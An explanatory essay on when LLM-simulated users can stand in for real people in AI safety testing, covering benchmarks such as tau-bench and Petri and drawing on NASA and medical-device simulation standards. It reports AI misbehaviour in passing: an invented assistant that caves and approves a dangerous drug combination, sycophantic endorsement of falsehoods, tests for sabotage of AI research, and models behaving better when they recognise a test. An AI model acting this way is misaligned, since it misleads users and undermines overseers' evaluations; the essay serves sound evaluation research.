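# When simulated users can stand in for real people in AI safety testing

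## What is a simulated user, and why do safety testers use one?

A simulated user is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that a tester has instructed to write the user's side of a conversation with an AI assistant. The two systems exchange several messages, and the tester examines how the assistant behaved. Companies use simulated users to check whether a customer-service assistant can process a refund. Safety researchers use them to find out whether a chatbot will approve a dangerous plan, agree with a falsehood or make a crisis worse. Usually no human takes part, but testers want the results to hold for real people. Whether they do depends on how the simulated user compares with the people it replaces.

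### How a test runs

The tester writes a persona, which describes the person to be played, and a goal for that person to pursue. A language model receives both as instructions and acts as the simulated user. It writes an opening message, which the testing software passes to the assistant being tested. The assistant replies, the simulated user responds, and the exchange continues until it reaches a turn limit or the simulated user produces a stop signal. A judge then scores the transcript. The judge is often a third language model working from a written rubric, but it can also be a person or a simple rule.

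In an invented example, a tester wants to know whether an assistant will stick to a warning about mixing medicines. The persona is Ruth, 61, who takes a prescription blood thinner, has a sore back and types in short, impatient sentences. Her goal is to get the assistant to approve of her taking ibuprofen as well. When she asks whether that is fine, the assistant says that the combination can cause serious bleeding and that she should call a pharmacist. Ruth replies that the pharmacy is shut and that her sister takes both without trouble. The assistant repeats the warning, more gently. She complains that it is treating her like a child, and the assistant apologises and tells her that a tablet or two will probably be all right. The judge's rubric counts any approval as a failure, so the third reply fails, although the assistant would have passed if the tester had sent only the opening question.

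Testers differ in how much they tell the simulated user about the test. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion chatbots, the model playing the user receives the persona, the scenario, the safety category being tested and instructions to apply pressure. The chatbot receives only its own character description, the conversation so far and a fixed cue to respond. The simulated user in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, saw only the conversation so far. A simulated user that is told about the test can probe for failures, so it should find more of them, but its failure count is a poorer guide to how often ordinary users would encounter them.

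### Writing the turns and rating the assistant

Some testers also have the simulated user fill in the kind of survey a customer might get after the conversation, rating whether the assistant solved the problem, whether it was efficient, and whether they would use it again. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how well simulated users give these ratings separately from how well they write messages. They compared 31 models with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks, using scales on which 100 means a perfect match with people.

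A model can be good at rating conversations as people do but bad at acting like a person, or the reverse. Claude 3 Haiku, a small, old model, gave ratings closer to the human ones than any other model in the paper's main table, with a score of 78.3. But its writing style was the least human in the table, scoring 22.1, while groups of people compared with one another score 87.4. GPT-5.1's reactions to the assistant's mistakes came closest to people's, but its ratings were the furthest from theirs among the eight proprietary models shown. A developer who has checked that a model rates conversations as customers do has therefore learned little about whether it can play a customer.

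### Why not use people?

The most obvious reason to use a simulated user is that it costs less than a person. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), each conversation cost 61 cents in model fees, including 23 cents for the simulated customer. When Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) later gave people tasks from the same test in *Lost in Simulation*, they expected four tasks to take 35 to 40 minutes. Human red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures, is slower still and hard to standardise. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* that human red teamers may also drift into stereotyped strategies. A tester can start a simulated user from the same instructions a hundred times and change only the assistant, whereas a person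 would remember the earlier conversations.

Testers also use simulated users to avoid harming real ones. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* describes a chatbot built to assess dangers such as suicide. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested it on simulated scenarios based on earlier participants' responses rather than on patients in crisis. *MHSafeEval* (2026) likewise simulates vulnerable users because experimenting on real ones might cause psychological harm. The argument also applies in milder cases, since simulation lets developers revise a chatbot quickly without exposing its users to the bad versions, as *DIAL* (2025) notes. Protecting people is probably the strongest reason to use simulated users, but where experimenting on people is least acceptable, testers will also tend to have the fewest records of real people to check the simulated ones against.

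Testers use simulated users because some failures, such as giving in to pressure or forgetting a constraint the user mentioned earlier, can't be seen in the answer to a single question. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) lists lost context, missed constraints and poor planning of trips with several stops among the faults that single-turn tests have trouble assessing. In medicine, *TAF-MED* (2026) examined how models respond to people who say they intend to treat themselves. Of 4,000 conversations, 2,915 opened with a safe answer, and 61.4% of those later turned unsafe, most at the next reply.

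A fixed script of follow-up messages can catch some of this, but it cannot answer the assistant's questions or press further when the assistant partly concedes a point. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *SPINE* that assistants abandoned correct positions substantially more often when a simulated user adapted to their replies than when the messages came from a pre-generated script. Single-turn tests are still informative, because a bad first answer is often followed by more. In *EUDAIMONIA*, when a conversation began with a violation, the violation rate was about 68% in each of the next three replies.

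### Current uses

The best-known design comes from customer service. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024 with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task gives the simulated customer an identity, a request and some preferences, which the assistant cannot see. The assistant has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database, and the customer cannot see the assistant using the tools. In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop's rules allow only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money and wants to hear both amounts. Her instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief". The model playing her writes a stop marker when it has finished.

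Yao and colleagues grade each conversation by a rule that multiplies two scores, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome, and the second is 1 if the assistant's messages contain the required information. For Mei, the database must show the bottle's return and no other change, and the messages must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can otherwise take any course. This works only if each instruction permits exactly one outcome, so the researchers ran trial conversations and reworded the instructions until they found no ambiguity left. They acknowledge that an assistant could break the shop's policy by processing the return without asking Mei to confirm, and still pass.

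Repeated runs let testers measure consistency. Yao and colleagues named this measure pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. Six successes in eight runs give 75% for one attempt, 15/28 or about 54% for two, and 15/70 or about 21% for four. GPT-4o, the best assistant in the 2024 test, solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all of eight attempts. The researchers had set the assistant's wording to vary as little as possible and let the customer's vary freely, so much of that inconsistency probably began with small differences in how the simulated customer worded its messages.

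Later versions gave the customer more to do. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the simulated user has a mock phone, and the assistant must talk it through steps such as turning off airplane mode. Some personas have little technical knowledge. The researchers also counted the simulated user's errors and found a rate of 40% in the older retail tasks, with 12% critical. On the phone tasks, where the tools limit what the user can do, the rate was 16%, with 6% critical. In March 2026, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* added simulated callers who interrupt, speak with accents and ring from noisy cafés, and it fixed many faulty tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark modelled on the series, reports that some unsolvable or ambiguous tasks remain.

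Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems act as their developers intend, use the same loop to look for a wider range of bad behaviour. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user and invents the results of any tools the assistant calls, and a judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception or encouraging a user's delusions. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different message, which a real user cannot do. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Anthropic has since used Petri in assessing every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onward, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. The auditor model has to invent each environment from scratch,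 and *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) warns that the result can look contrived enough to reveal the test.

Other tests focus on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. Tang and colleagues built a simulated user that defends a false belief for up to 25 turns, choosing each time from 24 tactics, nearly all of them logical fallacies. They instructed it never to concede. On 100 questions based on false assumptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had endorsed the falsehood, or failed to correct it at the start, in 51% of cases by the fifth turn and 97% by the last. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 25% and 65%.

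Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that this amounts to near-continuous cross-examination. Their own simulated users have a plan, a personal background and a texting style, send only five messages, and accept correction in the mildest scenarios. The researchers built two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a chosen model fail, kept that one. Their users are designed to be more lifelike, but the selection still favours scenarios that make models fail, and neither test's failure rate estimates how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

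The ethical case for simulation is clearest in mental health. Weilnhammer and colleagues combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 resulting users three times against nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used simulated suicide crises to test companion apps already on the market. *VERA-MH* (2026), another simulated test of suicide risk, states that such conversations are only as good as the user models' imitation of real people.

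### An older problem

Simulated users long predate today's chatbots. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical one for spoken dialogue systems. It chose the user's next action, such as naming a departure city, from probabilities that depended only on the system's last action, so its answers often made no sense in the wider conversation. Other researchers wrote rules by hand, which always produced the same answer in a given situation. In 2005 Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, tested leading methods on 697 travel-booking dialogues and found that simple statistics were still enough to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. They also saw that a simulator could easily pass a crude check, such as matching the average length of real calls, by hanging up after exactly that many turns.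 The agenda-based simulator of 2007, which *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes as widely used, combined a goal with a stack of pending actions, taking its next move from the top and keeping a goodbye at the bottom. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) still found no widely accepted measure of how closely simulators resemble people, and *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) named the gap between simulators and humans as the major limitation of training dialogue systems with simulated users.

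Language models removed the most obvious defect, because they can write fluent and relevant messages on almost any subject. Even with fluent messages, Ruth's conversation proves only that the assistant can be worn down in three messages. It doesn't show how many real patients would get the same bad advice, since some would stop after the first warning and others would never think to mention the blood thinner. Seshadri and colleagues break the question of whether a test result holds for people into parts that a tester can check: whether the result stays the same when a different model plays the user, whether it matches what happens with real people, and whether it matches equally well for people who differ in age, dialect or country.

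## What do engineers require before they rely on a simulation?

When the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues recount the episode in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* to explain why NASA later wrote rules for relying on simulations.

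Crater dated from the Apollo programme, when engineers used it to estimate the pits that tiny meteoroids leave in a spacecraft. Between 1979 and 1985, engineers adapted it to the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Crater overestimated damage within the range of its test data, which is safer than underestimating it. Nobody knew how accurate it was outside that range, and the foam was about 400 times larger than anything in the test data. The engineer who ran the analysis had the required training and certificate but had used Crater only twice before.

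Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers did not accept this, because Crater had predicted deeper holes than formed in tests with small projectiles and did not account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam had not gone through. On 1 February Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died. The fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, not in the tiles, but the engineers had relied mainly on judgement there too.

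Their correction would have been reasonable for a small projectile. But Crater's error on small projectiles is a poor guide to its error on a large one, and it could just as well have underestimated the damage from the foam. A safety tester would make the same mistake by assuming that a simulated user who exaggerates failures in refund requests must also exaggerate them in suicidal crises.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised the use of Crater so far outside its test data, by an inexperienced analyst and without active help from the specialists who knew the tiles best. It also found that nobody had fully presented the assumptions and uncertainties to the mission's managers. In January 2004 a NASA team applying the board's lessons across the agency called for a standard on developing, documenting and operating simulations. Meanwhile, NASA was spending tens of millions of dollars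 on new models to get the shuttle flying again. In 2005 an independent task group found that the developers had left validation planning to the end and used no data from earlier flights. It warned that "experience and instinct are poor substitutes for careful analysis of uncertainty". NASA issued the standard in July 2008 and revised it in 2016 and 2024.

### Verification and validation

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) distinguishes verification, which checks that a simulation does what its designers specified, from validation, which checks how closely it represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". Suppose a simulated user is instructed to stop after ten messages. If it keeps going, it fails verification. If it stops at ten but real people give up after three, it has a validation problem.

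In a handbook on applying the standard, NASA (2026) advises developers to finish verification before comparing the simulation with reality. If they skip verification and the two disagree, they may blame the design when the cause is a programming error. If the two agree, it may be by luck, and developers have little reason to expect the agreement to last under other conditions.

Software engineers also use these two words, but for them each check ends in a yes or a no. Blattnig and colleagues explain that validating a simulation generally doesn't, because it means judging how well the simulation represents the world. That also depends on the conditions. NASA calls the range of inputs over which a simulation has matched reality its domain of validation, and Crater's covered only small projectiles.

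Robert Sargent, a simulation researcher at Syracuse University, offers a more detailed scheme in *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2013), dividing the work into four activities. Suppose a hospital builds a simulation to find out whether a second triage nurse would shorten waiting times in its emergency department.

- **Data validity** means having adequate and correct data. The hospital needs accurate records of when patients arrived and how long each stage of treatment took.
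- **Conceptual model validation** means checking the theory and assumptions behind the simulation. The designers may have assumed that staff always see the most urgent patient first, which may not be true on a busy night.
- **Computerised model verification** means checking that the program carries out the design correctly. A bug might send the most urgent patients to the back of the queue.
- **Operational validation** means checking that the output is accurate enough for its purpose. The simulated waiting times should be close to the real ones, on quiet days and busy ones.

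Steele, in *Dimensions of Credibility in Models and Simulations*, builds on a simpler diagram by Sargent. Steele notes that the conceptual model rarely contains enough detail to program from, so analysts fill in the rest as they go. Steele recommends that they write down this more detailed version and check it against both the original concept and the real world.

Sargent also describes many techniques for these checks. The easiest is face validation, which means asking people who know the real system whether the simulation and its behaviour look reasonable. The hospital could show a simulated Saturday night to its senior nurses. They would probably notice if patients with broken arms were being treated before patients with heart attacks, but they might well miss a 20% error in the average wait. Sargent recommends face validation as an early check. For high confidence, he wants simulated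 and real output compared under several sets of conditions, and he warns that high confidence is usually impossible when nobody can observe the real system.

### How NASA applies this

A NASA project starts by rating how much a decision depends on the simulation, from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("controlling"). The rating is 5 if the simulation is the only information available, and 1 if there are ample flight or test data from the real system. The project also rates how bad a wrong decision could be, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", which includes death and permanent disability. NASA's sample grid combines the two ratings. It calls for full compliance with the standard when the simulation is the only evidence, even if the worst outcome is a minor injury, but gives managers discretion when the simulation hardly affects the decision, even if lives are at risk.

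NASA calls this combination criticality. Medical-device engineers call much the same thing model risk, which is the more common term. (NASA uses the confusingly similar "M&S risk", where M&S stands for models and simulations, for the chance that a simulation misrepresents the real system.)

Before 2024, NASA's method gave a single set of scores, which analysts worked out after they had used the simulation. The current edition has two assessments because one team often builds a simulation and another uses it. The capability assessment covers how the developers built the simulation, using five factors: the origin of their data, verification, validation, technical review, and management of the work. The results assessment covers one particular use, with six factors: whether the use fits what the developers approved, the origin of the input data, how well the analysts understand the uncertainty,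 how sensitive the results are to small changes, technical review, and management of the work. Crater might have earned respectable marks for capability, since it had test data and known limits, but its use on Columbia would have scored much worse in the results assessment.

Each factor receives a level from 0 to 4. A project can claim a level only if it meets every condition for that level. The standard defines the validation levels as follows, where "RWS" means the real-world system.

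| Level | Validation evidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | Results "compare favorably to measurements on the RWS in its operating environment", for "all response quantities", at points that "completely span the domain of operation" |
| 3 | Results compare favourably to measurements on the real system "in a representative environment", for "all important response quantities", at points that "significantly span" the domain |
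| 2 | Results compare favourably to "measurements from a representative system", for "at least some of the important response quantities", at points within the domain |
| 1 | "The model is conceptually validated": the intended use is clear, and the design is correct and addresses it |
| 0 | "Insufficient evidence" |

A project can also reach levels 2 to 4 if its simulation matches a more detailed one that meets the conditions for the same level. But the project cannot rise above level 1 until it has validated the simulation's underlying concept, however good the match.

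The definitions don't specify what "favorably" means, so each project has to set its own criteria. NASA tells developers to do this before validation testing begins, because a team short of money might otherwise settle for whatever result it gets. At a minimum, the range of uncertainty around the simulated average must overlap with the range around the measured one. This test is lenient, because few or noisy measurements produce a wide range that is easy to overlap. NASA recommends statistical tests as more reliable, and points out that a match under one set of conditions validates the simulation only under those conditions.

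A simulation can reach Level 4 without being a perfect copy. NASA's example simulates how much power the International Space Station gets from its solar panels, which depends on the shadows that other parts of the station cast on them. The simulation used a simplified shape for the station and largely left out light reflected from nearby equipment. Its predictions still matched measurements and video from orbit, which was enough for its purpose.

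Validation requires more than matching averages. If a real system reacts strongly to some change, NASA expects the simulation to react in the same direction and by a similar amount. A simulation of the hospital could reproduce last year's average wait exactly and still be wrong about the effect of adding a second nurse, which matters more for the hospital's decision.

Errors can also build up when one model's output is another's input. The task group that examined NASA's new shuttle models complained that the developers had checked each model separately without looking at the end result. NASA now recommends assessing each model and then the whole chain. The same advice fits a test in which one language model plays the user and another judges the transcript.

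### What decision makers must be told

Much of the standard concerns reporting. Whoever presents a result to decision makers must include an estimate of its uncertainty, or state clearly that none exists. They must also report:

- the level reached on every factor, and how far it falls short of the project's own target
- the findings of any technical reviews
- the qualifications of the people who built and ran the simulation
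- the risks of accepting the result, and the reasons for accepting them.

If analysts use the simulation outside its approved or validated range, they must label the results with a warning that states the limit, how far they exceeded it and how this could affect the results. For the Crater analysis, the warning would have had to state that the foam was about 400 times too large. NASA also recommends reporting dissenting technical opinions.

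But the standard sets no minimum levels. A project that reaches level 1 for validation can comply by reporting level 1, even if lives depend on the decision. NASA doesn't require technical reviews either, but projects must disclose the results of any they hold. The standard applies to a project only if a directive or contract requires it. Blattnig and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that a single document could not prescribe methods for fields as different as airflow and radiation. The standard therefore focuses on giving decision makers the information they need to judge for themselves.

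The handbook also has new guidance on AI. When an AI model predicts how a real system will respond, NASA wants the same kinds of evidence as for any other simulation, including a test on data the developers did not use in training. NASA acknowledges that developers often keep their training data secret, even when they publish the model, which "may make evaluating the AI model difficult or impossible". The handbook does not cover generative AI tools. A simulated user is hard to place in this scheme because it predicts how real people behave but is also a generative model, usually with secret training data.

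### Matching the evidence to the risk

Medical-device companies use simulations to show, for example, that an implant will not crack inside a patient. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging such simulations. NASA notes that the standard borrows several NASA concepts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews the devices before companies may sell them, finalised similar guidance in November 2023.

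The ASME procedure begins with a question of interest, which is the decision that someone has to make. The company then specifies the context of use, meaning what the simulation will contribute to the answer. Next it assesses the model risk, which combines model influence (the weight of the simulation compared with the other evidence) and decision consequence (the harm that a wrong decision could cause). Finally, the company sets credibility goals in proportion to the risk and gathers evidence to meet them.

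A company that makes a hip implant in ten sizes might want to know whether they will all survive years of walking. It could simulate all ten, then test the size most likely to crack in a machine that imitates walking. Or it could submit the simulation alone. The question and the harm if an implant breaks are the same in both cases. But without the machine test, nothing else would catch an error in the simulation, so the company needs much stronger evidence that the simulation is accurate. The same simulation can therefore be good enough for one context of use and inadequate for another.

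V&V 40 breaks credibility into 13 factors, and the company chooses how rigorous to be on each. In a validation test, for example, it might use one physical implant, several, or enough for a statistical analysis. Some factors concern applicability, or how relevant the validation tests are to the context of use. A company that validated its simulation on young, light patients would have to explain why the results should hold for old, heavy ones.

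V&V 40 is more demanding than NASA's approach in one respect, because it requires the company to justify the rigour of each check by the size of the risk. NASA uses criticality largely to decide which projects should follow its standard, and lets those projects set their own targets.

The FDA accepts a wider range of evidence than the laboratory comparisons at the centre of V&V 40. One kind is a population-level comparison, in which a company simulates a group of patients and checks whether their results are spread out like those of real patients in a clinical study, without having to match each simulated patient to a real one. The FDA also keeps calibration separate from validation. If developers adjust a model to fit a set of data, its fit to those data is weak evidence that it will predict anything new.

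Companies following the guidance judge the evidence twice. Before the main studies, they ask whether meeting their goals would justify relying on the simulation. Afterwards, they ask whether the results do justify it. If not, they can collect more evidence, improve the simulation or give it a smaller role in the decision. The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, but not stand-alone AI models. In January 2025, however, the FDA proposed applying the same concepts (question of interest, context of use and model risk) to AI models that support decisions about drugs.

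### Do credibility scores measure the right thing?

Barna Szabó, an engineer at the simulation software company ESRD, argues that both the NASA and ASME standards assess credibility, meaning whether people carried out the proper checks, when a decision maker needs reliability, meaning how accurate a particular prediction is. In one of his examples, a commander must either destroy a helicopter damaged in a war zone or have someone fly it 250 miles to a repair facility. The commander needs to know the probability of a catastrophic failure on the way, which a chart showing level 3 for validation and level 2 for uncertainty does not give.

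Sargent is also sceptical of scores. He argues that a simulation can pass overall and still have a defect that needs fixing, and that a score can make people overconfident by making a subjective judgement look objective. NASA avoids part of this problem by telling projects not to combine the scores for different factors, so a high score for management cannot make up for a low one for validation.

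NASA faced similar complaints when it introduced its original eight-factor scale. Steele answered the charge of subjectivity by saying that all simulation involves subjective judgement, as do the decisions that follow, and that the scale was meant to inform the decision maker. This does little to answer Szabó's objection, because someone can be well informed about a simulation's history and still not know how wrong it might be.

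Under the standard, a project can score above level 1 for validation only if it shows that its results match measurements or a better simulation, so the score depends on more than paperwork. NASA also asks for an estimate of uncertainty alongside the scores, but a project can satisfy that requirement by stating that it has no estimate. Szabó is therefore right that a simulation can comply with the standard without anyone knowing the size of its errors. The levels are useful for finding gaps in the evidence, but decision makers should also ask for the expected error in the quantity their decision depends on.

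### The difficulty with simulating people

Szabó wants engineers to estimate part of that error by solving the same equations in finer and finer detail until the answer barely changes. This works only if the equations have an exact solution. Nobody has such equations for human behaviour, so anyone simulating people has to rely much more on comparing the simulated people with real ones.

Military researchers had trouble checking simulated people against real ones long before language models existed. Armed forces use simulated soldiers for training and for comparing weapons. A steel beam bends by nearly the same amount each time it carries the same load, but soldiers under fire may act differently from one another and from one day to the next. Researchers therefore need many observations to learn the range of normal behaviour, but real battles provide few, and nobody can stage a battle as an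 experiment.

Engineers can observe training exercises instead of combat, but these are only a partial substitute. Steele suggests judging comparison data by how closely both the system and its environment resemble those being simulated. An exercise involves real soldiers, but they know that nobody is trying to kill them. The same difficulty arises when researchers pay volunteers to act out a crisis with a chatbot.

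Because it had so little to compare simulations against, the US Department of Defense routinely relied on face validation, in which experts judge whether a simulation looks realistic. *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models* (Goerger, McGinnis and Darken, 2005) reports experiments on how experts judge simulated individuals in close urban combat, and recommends ways to reduce the problems with relying on their judgements.

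Face validation is probably even less informative for simulated users, because a fluent message can look believable when a real person in that situation would have written something quite different, or nothing at all. An expert reading one transcript at a time can't see that simulated users give up too rarely, or that a hundred of them react the same way.

Conversations with chatbots are much easier to record than battles. For everyday uses such as refunds, a company may already have thousands of real transcripts, so it can compare simulated users with real ones directly and has little reason to rely on expert opinion alone.

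## What would a safety tester have to show for each kind of claim?

One test result can support several claims. A tester who reports that an assistant gave dangerous advice in 8% of simulated conversations might mean only that it can give such advice, or that it is worse than a rival that scored 5%, or that about one in twelve real users will get such advice. Each claim is a separate context of use and needs different evidence about the simulated user.

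| Claim | What the simulated user must get right | Human reference data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can fail in this way | The messages in the failed conversation are ones a real person might send | Real messages from similar situations |
| Assistant A is safer than assistant B | It treats both assistants as real users would, and stays the same kind of person with each | Results from people randomly assigned to A or B |
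| This change made the assistant safer | It reacts to the change as people do, in direction and roughly in size | An experiment that gives some people the old version and others the new one |
| The assistant fails at rate *x* in real use | The mix of people, topics, wording and stopping points matches ordinary use | A representative sample of real conversations |
| The assistant is safe for this group | It covers the range of behaviour in the group, including its unusual members | Records from that group, with enough people to include rare cases |

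### Finding a failure and finding none

The easiest claim to support is that an assistant can fail in a certain way. Everything that Crater produced was a prediction, but in a simulated conversation only the user's side is simulated. The assistant's replies are what the real system wrote. To conclude that it could fail with a real person, the tester needs three premises:

1. The assistant would reply in much the same way if a person sent the same messages.
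2. A real person might send them.
3. The result really is a failure, and the assistant is responsible for it.

None of these requires the simulated user to be typical. Ruth, the invented patient on blood thinners, might be convincing in only one conversation out of 100. If a pharmacist reads that conversation and recognises the way patients argue, the developer has a fault to fix.

A clean result needs stronger premises:

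1. The simulated conversations contained no failures.
2. They included the things people do that would make the assistant fail.
3. The judge would have noticed a failure.
4. The assistant did not behave better because it recognised a test.

Coverage is usually the weak point, and testers can't check it by reading the transcripts because the missing messages aren't there. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes one way coverage can fail. Naous and colleagues trained models on real conversations to play users, and assistants did substantially worse with these models than with the usual, overly cooperative simulated users. Zhou and colleagues conclude that success with a simulated user shows only that an assistant can handle that simulated user.

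The same asymmetry applies to AI testing in general. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a system's capabilities, but not an upper bound. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls safety an "evidence-of-absence problem". When a test finds no fault, a tester can make that result more informative by running the same simulated user against an assistant with a known fault. If the simulated user fails to expose the known fault, its failure to find one in another assistant is only weak evidence that the other assistant is safe.

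Failures found in testing are not always sound evidence either, because the simulated user may have caused them. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), 137 of 500 tasks failed with an ordinary simulated user. Half of the errors were goal drift, such as skipping a step or doing things out of order. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time, so blaming it for all 137 failures would have been wrong in nearly every case. Other simulated users do much better. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two annotators reviewed 194 conversations and found only 4 with user errors that could prevent success.

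Testers should not throw out every conversation in which the user makes a mistake, since real people make mistakes too. If a customer gives the wrong order number and the assistant refunds a stranger, the assistant has still failed. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that assistants succeeded in 61% of customer-service conversations with real people, and in 75% after the researchers removed failures caused by the user or the test environment.

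A conversation can also be free of such errors and still be one that no real person would have. Tang and colleagues' simulated user never concedes, so it may produce some conversations like this. A tester concerned with ordinary users needs to check whether real people would have the simulated conversations. This hardly matters for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can send anything, including messages written by a language model.

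One check is to mix simulated and real transcripts and ask people which is which. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators were right 51.6% of the time, which is about chance. They judged 72% of the simulated transcripts and 75% of the real ones to be real. But there were only 16 transcripts of each kind, and the annotators hardly agreed with one another, so they may have been poor at the task.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* has a model compare each test transcript with a real one and pick the more realistic. Ten of the 30 real transcripts contain misbehaviour by the assistant, so misbehaviour alone does not reveal which transcript is the test. When the assistant fails in a conversation that looks odd, a tester can also have a person rewrite the odd messages and check whether the assistant still fails.

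A crude simulated user is good enough for finding failures, provided that someone checks the failed conversations, which may take a few minutes each. But to rely on a test that found no failures, the tester has to know what a whole population of users does.

### Comparing two assistants

A comparison between assistants can be correct even when the simulation has a good deal of error. If, with every assistant, a simulated user provokes twice as many failures as real people do, the ranking is still correct.

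Engineers depend on errors cancelling in this way. Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, simulated the bending of titanium plates that hold broken ribs together. Their simulation matched laboratory tests to within 5%, and they used it to predict that adding screw holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%. Such a small difference is meaningful only if the simulation is wrong by almost the same amount for both designs, which is a reasonable assumption for two similar titanium plates.

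It is less reasonable for simulated users, because they can turn into different people depending on which assistant they meet. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In their example, the persona says only that the user is a 30-year-old man. A health coach that uses technical terms may lead the model to play a serious athlete, while one that uses general terms may lead it to play someone less active. This happens because the model uses the whole conversation to fill in whatever the persona leaves out.

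In a randomised trial with people, the expected result for assistant *a* is a sum over every kind of person *x*:

result for *x* with *a* × P(*x* | persona)

With simulated users, the second term becomes P(*x* | persona, *a*), so the mix of people depends on the assistant.

Suppose two equally safe assistants each fail 10% of users with a long history of panic attacks and 2% of everyone else. If half of real users have such a history, both assistants fail 6% of the time. But if the model simulating users plays someone with that history in 75% of conversations with assistant A and 25% of those with assistant B, the test will show failure rates of 8% and 4%, making A look twice as dangerous as B.

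Lin and colleagues propose asking the simulated users about traits that the assistant could not have changed, such as race, and comparing the answers. They measure drift as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions. In the panic example this gives 0.5, on a scale from 0 (identical groups) to 1 (no overlap). Small samples will show some difference even without drift. The check can also miss drift in traits that nobody asks about.

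To claim that a change made an assistant safer, a tester also has to know that simulated users don't react to changes that have no effect on real people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which language models played the participants in 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. These were psychology and management experiments rather than conversations with assistants, but a developer who tests ten useless changes on simulated users should expect some of them to look like improvements.

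Engineers often use a simulated user to find a fault in an assistant, fix it, and then test the fix with the same simulated user. Under the FDA's distinction between calibration and validation, this test does not count as validation, because the engineers have adjusted the assistant to suit that user. They need to test the fix with real people, or at least a different simulated user, to find out whether it works more widely.

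### Rates in real use

For a claim about real use, a tester has to show that the conversations are believable and that they occur in the right mix. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested forecasts of a model's behavior in real use without simulating users. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of bad replies with the rate after release.

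When the real rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from deliberately difficult prompts. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but one was badly wrong, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

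The researchers traced their largest errors mostly to differences in the technical set-up, such as how tools behaved. Without these, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. But the researchers started from what real users wrote, which a simulated user has to imitate accurately. Rates measured with simulated users therefore probably need much wider margins until someone has compared them with real ones.

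Few testers can make that comparison. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see real conversations, which are private. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats, instead and found that the forecasts were weaker but still informative.

### Safety for a particular group

To claim that an assistant is safe for teenagers, or for people with psychosis, a tester needs a test that covers how those people behave and finds no failures. Simulating the typical member of the group accurately is not enough, because the people at greatest risk are often atypical. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to play an "average persona". They reviewed 21 studies that used language models to simulate people. Fewer than half checked how much the simulated people varied, and most of those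 that did found less variation than among real people.

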